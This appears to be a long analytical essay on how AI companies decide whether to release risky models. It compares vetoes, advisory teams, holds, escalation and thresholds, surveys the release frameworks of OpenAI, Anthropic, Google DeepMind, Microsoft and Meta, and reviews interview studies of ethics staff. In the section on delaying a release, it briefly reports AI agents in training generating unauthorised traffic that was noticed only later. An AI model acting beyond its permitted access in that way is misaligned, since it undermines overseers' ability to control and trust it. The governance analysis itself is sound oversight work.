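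Supporters of advisory teams reply that an organisation chart is poor evidence of influence either way. Electroworks moved its risk function from reporting to the chief executive to reporting to the treasurer, and Mikes found that its reach did not shrink. Conversely, Kaplan and Mikes point out that surveys counting risk departments do not measure how often the staff prevented a dangerous project. A company that wants outsiders to believe in its advisers could publish examples of releases it changed on their advice. If it cannot find any, critics who doubt the advisers' influence are probably right.

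Frameworks can also fail by recording risks that nobody then reduces. Before Lewis took over, Electroworks hired four consultancies in succession and paid each a quarter of a million dollars. Each time, he said, the company got "a nice report. But nothing happened". The toy company's first attempt at planning for different futures used scenarios from the World Economic Forum, and Hirschman's report on it ended up in people's drawers because managers could not relate to the scenarios. JPL's engineers mixed up their units even though it had quality checklists. Both companies in Mikes's study did better once they connected the paperwork to something managers already cared about, which was the investment budget at Electroworks and the annual business plan at the toy company. If the voice cloner's risk register says "voice check fails 4% of the time", that entry needs an engineer's name, a repair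 date and money for the work, or it will mainly prove that the company knew about the problem.

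## The case for dividing the decision between the team, executives and the board

A third view is that a company can give different parts of the decision to different people. People who argue for a veto or for advice usually assume that one party should have the last word on everything. Under a divided arrangement, for example, directors could set the limit on failed voice checks, the responsible-AI team could measure the failure rate, and the vice president could decide whatever the limit doesn't settle.

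Dividing the decision combines the reviewers' knowledge of the harm with the vice president's knowledge of the customers and the directors' mandate. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes such a split for models that a company uses internally. One team supervises their use and writes a report, and a separate board, possibly of outside experts, makes the final decision. The danger is that everyone relies on someone else to object. At least six designs for dividing the decision are meant to prevent this, but a determined executive can get around each of them.

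### Delaying a release

A reviewer can delay a release when she is not certain enough to veto it. If she is wrong about the voice cloner, the company usually loses two weeks, and the engineers can spend that time testing a better safeguard.

If a hold has a fixed length and nobody has to answer the team's concern, the vice president can wait and launch the same product on day fifteen with the same 4% failure rate. But a hold that lasts until the team is satisfied gives the team a veto. A charter could allow one hold per concern, require a written answer, and let someone outside both groups judge the answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for outside supervisors, who could order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

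The length of a hold is also hard to choose. Two weeks might be long enough to lose the hospital contract but too short to understand a problem. Engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues they did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Those agents were in training and testing, not awaiting release, but a two-week hold placed when the engineers noticed the traffic would have expired well before the audit.

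### A signed override

A company can let the responsible-AI team's objection stop a release until one named executive overrides it in writing. That executive should not be the person whose launch is at stake. That person can't release the feature by ignoring the objection, as they could if the team only gave advice.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to record a decision before acting on it. The record should state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether the company could still reverse course. Someone adds the outcome later. An outside supervisor would see the objectors' names but the public would not, which should make it safer for a junior tester to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the pressure this record creates to that of Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose senior judges cannot stop a bill but publish their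 opinion of it, so a government ignoring their opinion has to do so openly.

An executive who has signed thirty overrides without consequence may barely read the next one. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration". Staff can also add the objection after the launch, which makes it look as if someone considered it in time, or they may never write it down because they worry that a court will read it.

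An executive who expects harsh consequences for every bad outcome may turn down useful products, just as some surgeons refuse the sickest patients to protect their death rates. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the executive on what she knew and how she answered the warning, not on whether harm followed. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea. They concede that the theories behind it do not establish that it will work.

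### Automatic escalation to the board

The leader of the team may not want to make an enemy of the vice president by going over his head. If the charter sends every objection upwards after three days without agreement, she doesn't have to decide whether to escalate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a path from a named senior person to the company's board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

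Part-time boards can be slow. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon's ethics board had only two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, normally needed eight weeks' notice to meet in person and two days' notice to meet remotely. If a team objected on Tuesday to a Friday launch, a board that needed two days' notice could barely meet in time. Any slower board would meet after the launch, so escalation needs to put the release on hold until the board answers.

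The vice president can still promise a fix, declare the objection resolved and release the product. Only the person who raised the objection should be able to close it, although the vice president can pressure her too. The team can also make the process fail by sending the directors so many minor disputes that they stop reading them.

Directors also depend heavily on what executives tell them, as Schuett points out. If the vice president writes the summary, a 4% failure rate may reach them as "96% effective", so the team's own memo should go with it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, distinguishes between running a company and supervising the people who run it. The memo should reach directors who supervise, because otherwise the objection stays within management.

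### Thresholds that require evidence

With a threshold, the company decides in advance which test result or capability will stop a release and what evidence would allow it to proceed. If that evidence is missing, for example because testing is unfinished, the release waits without anyone having to object. Similarly, companies that sign the European code agree to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a release in nine of twelve developers' policies.

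This works best for harms that people can test. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unauthorised attempts succeed, engineers need to see about 300 attempts fail in a row. A limit of one in a million would take about three million, and some catastrophes can't be tested safely even once. Developers therefore often set thresholds for what a model can do, then argue in writing that their safeguards are good enough. At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether that argument is adequate, so someone still has to make a judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that discretion remains when there are rules, because the rules "relocate it into defining, measuring, and verifying the trigger".

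A company can defeat the purpose of a threshold by setting it too leniently. METR quotes an xAI policy that accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on one test. A company could also revise a threshold to suit its test results. One of the European code's deadlines for confirming a company's safety framework falls two weeks before a model goes on the market, when the company may already have most of its results. However, the code requires a log explaining every later change, which makes such a revision easier to spot.

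Even when a company sets its thresholds honestly, they leave gaps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to get developers to apply their criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them, and how to judge total risk when some risks are much easier to measure than others. A model could narrowly pass every test and still carry more total risk than anyone would have accepted. Rosenbacke and colleagues also worry about "review debt", where a company starts on its next model before it has answered important questions about the last one. They want each company to publish in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step.

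### Approval by two people

Requiring two signatures reduces the chance that one person's mistake releases a dangerous product. If each approver misses one dangerous release in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in twenty-five. But requiring two signatures also blocks more safe releases. If each approver wrongly rejects one safe release in ten, again independently, together they will block 19% of them.

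The benefit disappears if the two approvers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they read the same summary, report to the same boss and earn the same launch bonus. Each may also assume that the other has checked the evidence. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives because this can dilute it. A company can partly avoid this problem by requiring two people to consent but making one of them answer for the result. Under Sweden's 1809 constitution, the king's decision was void without a minister's signature, and the minister answered for it.

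The two-person rule effectively gives the responsible-AI team a veto only if the team's head is one of the two signatories. If both are executives, the team still only advises. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, let its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approve temporary safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues reserve the rule for irreversible decisions, which seems sensible because applying it more widely could delay many safe releases.

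### A veto for a few severe harms

The remaining design gives the team a veto over a short list of harms, such as help with biological weapons, and an advisory role on everything else. The voice cloner would not be on the list, so the vice president would decide whether 4% is acceptable. The design answers much of the objection about mandate, because the directors choose the harms in advance. It also rarely slows ordinary launches.

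Who decides then depends on how the company classifies a release. Sahoo and colleagues suggest "credible military integration" as one trigger, and someone has to decide what is credible. A product group that classifies its own releases has a reason to choose the harmless category, but if the responsible-AI team does it, the team can gradually extend its own veto. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the law, where an unclear line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" can let systems in everyday internal use escape the rules.

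Smaller harms can also add up. Ten products that each allow a modest amount of fraud may do more damage than one product the team would block, but none of the ten would be on the list.

### The three lines model

The three lines model is the best-known way of dividing this work. In Schuett's version, the first line is the managers and researchers who build products and manage their risks, up to the executive in charge of product development or research. The second line is specialists who supply expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the first two and reports directly to the board.

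The model leaves responsibility with the people closest to the risk, who can change the product, so the second line does not own the decision. Schuett places lawyers in the second line if they only support others and have no decision power, but in the first if they are responsible for compliance themselves. By the same reasoning, a responsible-AI team that approved launches would share ownership of them and could no longer challenge them from outside. Schuett says that safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work, but that AI companies should arguably not give it to them, noting that these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk.

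In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit alone does, such as a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of other units. The sample was small, though, and perceived risk may differ from actual risk.

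Schuett reports serious criticisms. Companies have often rewarded the first line for profit rather than caution. The second line tends to be too close to the people seeking those profits, may lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that it sees only what they choose to show it. The auditors may not know enough either. Extra layers can also create false confidence, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", and they cost money.

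He thinks companies can address these problems, and that how they implement the model probably matters more than the model itself. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to prove wrong, since its supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation.

Internal auditors could at least check whether the other designs work as promised, for instance whether executives signed overrides before launch and whether objections reached the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, think such governance audits cost less and disrupt releases less than audits of the models. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three more might come out before an annual audit revealed that a company had skipped a check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve developers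 a score of zero for internal audit of AI risk.

### Binding and non-binding decisions

Schuett and colleagues expect an ethics board with binding powers to reduce risk more than an advisory one, and to be a more credible commitment. They also expect many companies to refuse to create one because they would lose power, and note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board.

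A board that cannot block a release can still put pressure on the company. It can publish its decision, its members can resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can object. This pressure works only if outsiders hear about the dispute and care about it, and each member can use resignation only once.

A company that defies even a binding decision may only have to pay damages, so binding and non-binding decisions differ partly in how much a company loses by ignoring them. Like ordinary advice, a binding decision is therefore least likely to stop the most valuable launch.

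### Where the three views part

Supporters of the three views disagree about four questions of fact.

The case for dividing the decision depends partly on whether a team gains more influence from authority or from cooperation. Product groups that fear a refusal may fix problems early, or they may hide them. Dividing the decision makes sense if a team can hold a limited power without losing the product groups' trust. If engineers avoid anyone who can delay a launch, they will invite the team in less often, even if it can only impose a two-week delay.

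A veto works only if the reviewer is willing to refuse a release and the company obeys. Advice works only if an executive listens even when doing so is expensive, and escalation works only if directors read the memo and act on it. Cases where everyone agreed, or where waiting cost little, provide almost no evidence about whether an objection would hold up under pressure to release.

All three views usually rely on reviewers whom the company pays and can dismiss. If depending on the company makes them too agreeable, giving them a veto may achieve little more than asking for their advice, and the power to stop a release would have to go to someone outside the company.

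Most of these designs come from fields such as banking, medicine and aviation, and may not work in AI companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms but call them "principles, not proof", because advanced AI moves faster, crosses borders and can do irreversible harm. Schuett also doubts that findings from other industries would fully apply, since AI companies focus more on research and their products create a broader range of risks.

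## Who can stop a release at AI companies today

At five of the largest AI developers, published rules leave the final decision on releasing a powerful new model to executives or to a body the company does not clearly identify. Anthropic comes closest to giving a reviewer a veto, because its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a release alongside the chief executive. OpenAI gives a stronger power to refuse a release to a committee of directors, not to the people who test the models.

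The table below shows who has formal authority to stop the release of the most capable models. The rows for the last four companies are based on frameworks they published in 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Safety and Security Committee can halt a release; the board can reverse a decision | The chief executive can go ahead without the advisory group |
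| Anthropic | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Not specified; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear before the release | The release waits until both have decided |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | An "appropriate governance function" | Not specified | A model past a danger threshold waits for approval |
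| Microsoft | Experts who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | A high-risk model waits for approval |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | A high-risk model waits for safeguards |

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's main rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cover three kinds of capability: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. They apply only to severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Fraud with cloned voices falls far short of that, so the framework would not help anyone at OpenAI who wanted to block the release of a voice-cloning tool.

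Before OpenAI releases a model that might reach a threshold in its framework, staff run automated tests and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If the model has crossed one, the SAG then reads a report on the planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose different conditions. Under the framework, the SAG should keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

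The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the SAG, so the group cannot hold up a release by withholding its opinion. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions as needed.

OpenAI says it will not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses whether they do, but the chief executive can reject that assessment, and the release can then go ahead without any new safeguard.

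The SAG still has some influence that an ordinary adviser lacks. It decides whether the framework covers a release when that is unclear, which makes it harder for a product group to pass off a new model as a minor update. Employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so an executive who overruled the SAG could not count on keeping the decision secret from staff. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, but the framework does not explicitly require it to disclose a recommendation that leadership rejected.

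Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Leadership makes all final decisions under the framework, so it would presumably judge whether OpenAI had met these conditions. Advocates of a veto want someone other than leadership to be able to keep the requirements in place in this situation.

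### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company's business, and it sits above the chief executive. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become independent of management, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

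A year later, California and Delaware wrote a stronger version of this power into their terms for OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, it needed both states not to object. Its memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), signed on October 27, 2025, states that the SSC "has and will continue to have" authority to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The SSC can do so even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the commitments that Delaware obtained.

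The SSC can therefore block a model's release, for instance because its total risk is too high, even if the model has passed every test and both the SAG and the chief executive want to release it.

The memorandum also changes what decision-makers may consider. On safety and security, the corporation's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and it applies the same rule to the SSC's decisions. This partly answers the objection about mandate, because nobody deciding a safety question under this rule is supposed to weigh revenue. The directors and the SSC can still consider the good a model would do, since OpenAI's mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone.

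It is less clear whether a release can go ahead if the SSC does nothing. The memorandum provides for a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release needs its consent. But the SSC's power to halt releases suggests that they go ahead unless it intervenes. The difference matters most when directors are busy or hear about a problem late. The contract may settle the point, but OpenAI does not have to publish it, only to give it to the attorney general.

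The SSC also needs to find out about a problem before it can act. Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases, so much of its information comes from the people whose decisions it might reverse. It also hears regularly from safety and security staff and can demand reports, and its chair can attend every meeting of the corporation's board.

OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release than a power set out only in company policy. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in September 2024 and could presumably rewrite it, but a memorandum with the California attorney general requires it to notify him before making any material change. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The attorney general also supervises the charity,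 which gives the commitment more weight than a contract with an outside ethics board would have. However, the memorandum does not require his approval for a change, and it gives him no power to stop a release himself.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on the most advanced models and with the European code. It covers smaller disasters than the older framework, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. It also adds two risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

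In its new framework, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. California can fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks, so this commitment has more legal force than a voluntary promise. But OpenAI decides which level is acceptable, and the framework does not change the chain of command. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform a written justification for each release, and the details of who decides are still in the decision-making appendix of the older *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI published the new rules, it said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

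The SSC also has a limited role in changing these rules. OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions, and the company presents material ones to the SSC and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a more substantial change, reviews at each stage of a model's life. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before staff can use the model in their ordinary work and another before the public can use it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training the model or decide not to release it. This addresses part of METR's complaint that a decision at public release comes too late, because a model in internal use can already reach the company's source code, its Slack messages and the internet.

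OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may check the decisions at each stage, but it can influence only those that reach it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decisions. The SAG has firmer authority over disclosing safety incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose one, and 日本時事新聞 reports that if colleagues disagree, the SAG decides.

OpenAI has also been rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. It announced the rewrite in August, as its models approached or reached the framework's most dangerous level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached that level, "Critical", for cyberattacks. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The announcement still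 linked to the 2025 framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any major training run continues, and said that a framework to codify the practice was still in progress.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a revised *Preparedness Framework* by early December 2026. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, and that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company did pause some training and announce stronger protections for Astra, but outside the framework. The 2025 rules on who decides therefore still seem to be in force, although OpenAI wrote them when it had no model this dangerous.

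### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Under the May 2025 version, staff reported on a model's capabilities and, where necessary, its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk under the policy, then decided together whether to go ahead.

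The officer's listed duties included approving training and release decisions. If the officer refused, the chief executive could not easily claim to be following the policy, although the policy did not specify what should happen if the two disagreed. But in October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, to the post, so in practice the second approval came from another senior executive.

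Once both had agreed to proceed, they had to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. The policy did not require either body to approve a release. A board can always instruct its chief executive, and the Trust can influence the board by appointing directors, though that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Trust.

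Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version in February 2026. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust still have a role, but the commitment to hold back is weaker. Anthropic had previously committed to holding back if its safeguards were not ready. Time magazine reported that under the new version, the company would delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. An officer who wants to refuse a release while a competitor is ahead can now rely much less on the written policy.

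### Google DeepMind's unnamed decision-maker

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Under the framework, the company may not make the model generally available until someone in its governance judges the argument adequate.

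It is hard to tell who makes that judgement. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of suitable bodies, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, and joined them with "and/or". The September 2025 version refers to the "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition found it unclear who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment.

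Someone at an AI company may well have the power to stop a release, and senior staff may know exactly who. But a tester who finds a serious fault needs to know whom to tell, and if the release goes ahead anyway, outsiders need to know who decided.

### Microsoft's two routes

Microsoft also has a Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, for its most capable models. Experts assess a high-risk model before and after Microsoft adds safeguards, then send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance. In it, they must argue that the safeguards have lowered the risk enough, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executive officers or their delegates make the final decision, which leaves open how close to the product the person deciding might be. Microsoft says it will pause development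 and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, but here too the reviewers only advise the executives who decide.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI has more direct influence over ordinary products, which go through a different process. The office examines launches that could do serious harm more closely, in what is called a sensitive-uses review. Under the company's Responsible AI Standard, product groups must report such uses to the office and meet the additional requirements that follow.

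Such a requirement, like the 1% limit for the hypothetical voice cloner, can stop a launch without anyone calling it a veto. Microsoft had a real voice cloner, Custom Neural Voice. After a sensitive-uses review, the company restricted which customers could use it and added checks that the speaker was taking part. Microsoft's public descriptions don't make clear whether the office could hold out against a determined division leader. Such a dispute would probably go to Microsoft's council of vice presidents, which would again put executives in charge of the hardest cases.

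Microsoft and OpenAI once ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed their most capable models before release. A joint board has an advantage over an internal team because half of its members do not work for the company that wants to launch. But the two companies were commercial partners, so both could gain from the same release.

### Meta's leadership team

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorts models by how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta says it will stop developing a model in the most dangerous class and will not release one in the next class down until safeguards reduce the risk. The research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release. The reviewers inform this decision, but the framework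 gives them no way to block a release.

NPR reported in May 2025 that new features for Meta's apps used to need approval from risk assessors before they could reach users, but that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product group would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said that people would still examine new and complex issues.

If the plan worked as NPR described it, the assessors kept their power to refuse but reviewed far fewer launches. The process then depends heavily on the questionnaire, which is answered by the group that wants to ship. The Oversight Board does not provide the missing check, because its binding rulings cover content, not whether Meta releases a model.

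### How outsiders rate these arrangements

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, is the most detailed comparison of the companies' rules. It scores the published frameworks of twelve providers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how providers identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A provider that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would score 52%.

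One governance criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer, a senior person whose job is to manage risk rather than ship products. The median score was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve providers scored zero. Seven providers scored zero for internal audit, which gave outsiders no reason to think that anyone independent checks whether those companies follow their own release rules.

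These scores are for documents, so a company that has a capable risk officer but never mentions the post would get no credit for it. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about how companies behave, but better evidence that outsiders usually cannot identify a senior person responsible for refusing a dangerous release.

The AI Safety Index recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the SAG. This would take three changes. OpenAI would have to delete the sentence that lets leadership reject the SAG's recommendations. It would also have to stop leadership from deciding without the SAG, since leadership could otherwise avoid an unwelcome recommendation by not waiting for one. Finally, the chief executive would have to stop appointing the members every year, because a group that refused one major release might have different members by the next. The SAG would then hold a veto over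 a short list of severe harms, and OpenAI's executives would still decide everything else.

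## Whether a team gains more influence from authority or from cooperation

A responsible-AI team can stop a risky release only if it hears about the release, finds the problem and gets its objection upheld. A veto helps the team uphold its objections, but critics think it also makes the team less likely to hear about risky releases, because product groups will show less of their work to a team that can block it.

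In interviews, members of responsible-AI teams mostly say they want more authority. Those who relied on persuasion describe product groups that were friendly until a launch date was at risk. But few of them had ever held a veto, so most could not compare the two approaches. Critics of a veto warn that product groups would hide information from a team that could block their releases, and economic theory and the history of American aviation suggest that they have a point. Whether a veto is still worth having depends on how much the product groups would hide.

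### What ethics staff said between 2019 and 2024

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on fieldwork at industry meetings and interviews with 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The interviews took place when technology companies were hiring their first "ethics owners" after a run of scandals. Most of the 17 led teams and had some responsibility for ethics, which they tried to fit into what their companies already rewarded, such as clicks, launches and revenue. One senior research leader said that if a review is "a roadblock that has no value, people literally won't do it", since nobody makes them. The remark could support either making reviews useful or making them compulsory.

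*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven interviewees did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, and 14 worked alone. Their organisations mostly acted after bad publicity or because they feared it. Some staff used that fear by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. Most interviewees imagined a future in which their company would require a responsible-AI review before releasing a new feature.

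The same paper's call for vetoes came from a separate workshop at a machine-learning conference. Thirteen groups of four to six people, all of them already interested in responsible AI, heard the early findings and then discussed an imaginary company. Their recommendation is the considered opinion of sympathetic people rather than a finding about companies that had tried a veto.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest picture of a team with no authority. It draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI, mostly at very large companies. Product teams were usually agreeable, but they resisted when ethics work conflicted with the schedule. One interviewee recalled the typical reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model,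 when few changes were still feasible, and the staff could not require an earlier review. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), ethics staff sometimes asked for a delay and the manager in charge refused.

These staff had become skilled at cooperation because they had no authority. One of them, whom the researchers call Kate, almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers. Instead, she offered to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting results. These approaches worked with people who were already interested. With teams that were indifferent or annoyed, some ethics staff gave up, so the products that most needed a review were probably the least likely to get one. The relationships were also fragile. An intern at one large company had three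 bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

Ali and colleagues also found some evidence of how much of a company a responsible-AI team reaches. One director said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers separately contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Six people are far too few for an estimate, but their replies give reason to doubt that advisers see nearly everything.

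A few interviewees worked at companies with firmer rules, which required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. These interviewees usually liked the arrangement. Ali also favours formal authority, though she warned Stanford HAI that product teams might treat the process as a checklist, completing the steps they were willing to take and ignoring the harder questions.

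### Measuring a problem and getting it fixed

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies. They could usually find and measure a problem, but they had much less say over whether anyone fixed it, because measuring a problem barely affects the product group, while fixing it can make the group miss its launch date. An applied scientist who joined the work three months before one major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

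Product groups also kept some release dates secret from these advisers. One product team would not provide test access that matched the real product, so the ethics staff wrote their own scripts to scrape its output. These advisers could not block a launch, yet they were treated the way critics of a veto predict product groups will treat people who can. Product groups may hide their work from anyone likely to create extra work for them, whether or not that person has a veto.

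Relying on persuasion also narrowed what the staff asked for. Staff persuaded product groups with three arguments: that a regulator might object, that the change would improve the product, or that a public-relations crisis was already under way. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule executives no matter how much they disagreed. But where a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, another interviewee saw "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Some staff at companies building generative AI said that colleagues had known about faults before they made the news.

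Several interviewees in the study did not want more power. They thought their job was to supply good analysis, and that they lacked the knowledge to weigh it against cost and usefulness. One was frustrated when product teams cut corners but still thought product managers should decide.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had a stronger position in negotiations at companies that required reviews before release, although disputes over who owned the decision continued. Some of these reviews had started as optional. Staff first spent time "banging on virtual doors" to get product groups to take part, improved the procedure, and then won leadership's support for making it compulsory. Those teams had cooperation before they had authority, which may explain why product groups accepted the compulsory review. A team that demands a compulsory review before it has a workable one may have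 a harder time.

### Review boards with and without the power to refuse

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) comes closest to comparing the two designs. It is based on interviews with 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them had a board that reviews algorithms, and five of those boards could decide whether a project went ahead.

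| Sector | What the board reviews | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Finance | Everything, more closely where the risk is higher | Consensus |
| Finance | Everything, more closely where the risk is higher | Consensus |
| Health | Whatever developers ask it to review | No power to decide |
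| Technology | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Government | Projects selected by risk | No power to decide |

Four of the five boards that could refuse a project reviewed every project, and none of the three advisory boards did. On paper, then, the boards with more authority saw more, whereas critics of a veto expect them to see less. The likely reason is that an organisation serious enough to let a board refuse projects also requires people to submit them.

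The comparison is weak, though. All five of the stronger boards were in health and finance, where regulators have accustomed people to outside checks, which could explain both the boards' power and their coverage. "Everything" also means everything that developers are supposed to submit, and a board cannot count models it was never told about.

No one knew which boards worked, either. Interviewees counted approvals, overdue findings or problems caught before launch, and one finance board treated the lack of public failures as success, but none could say what level would be good. Boards took longer when the stakes were higher. In finance, a low-risk approval could be almost instant, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. One health organisation could need more than a year to approve a tool connected to patient records.

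### Newer studies

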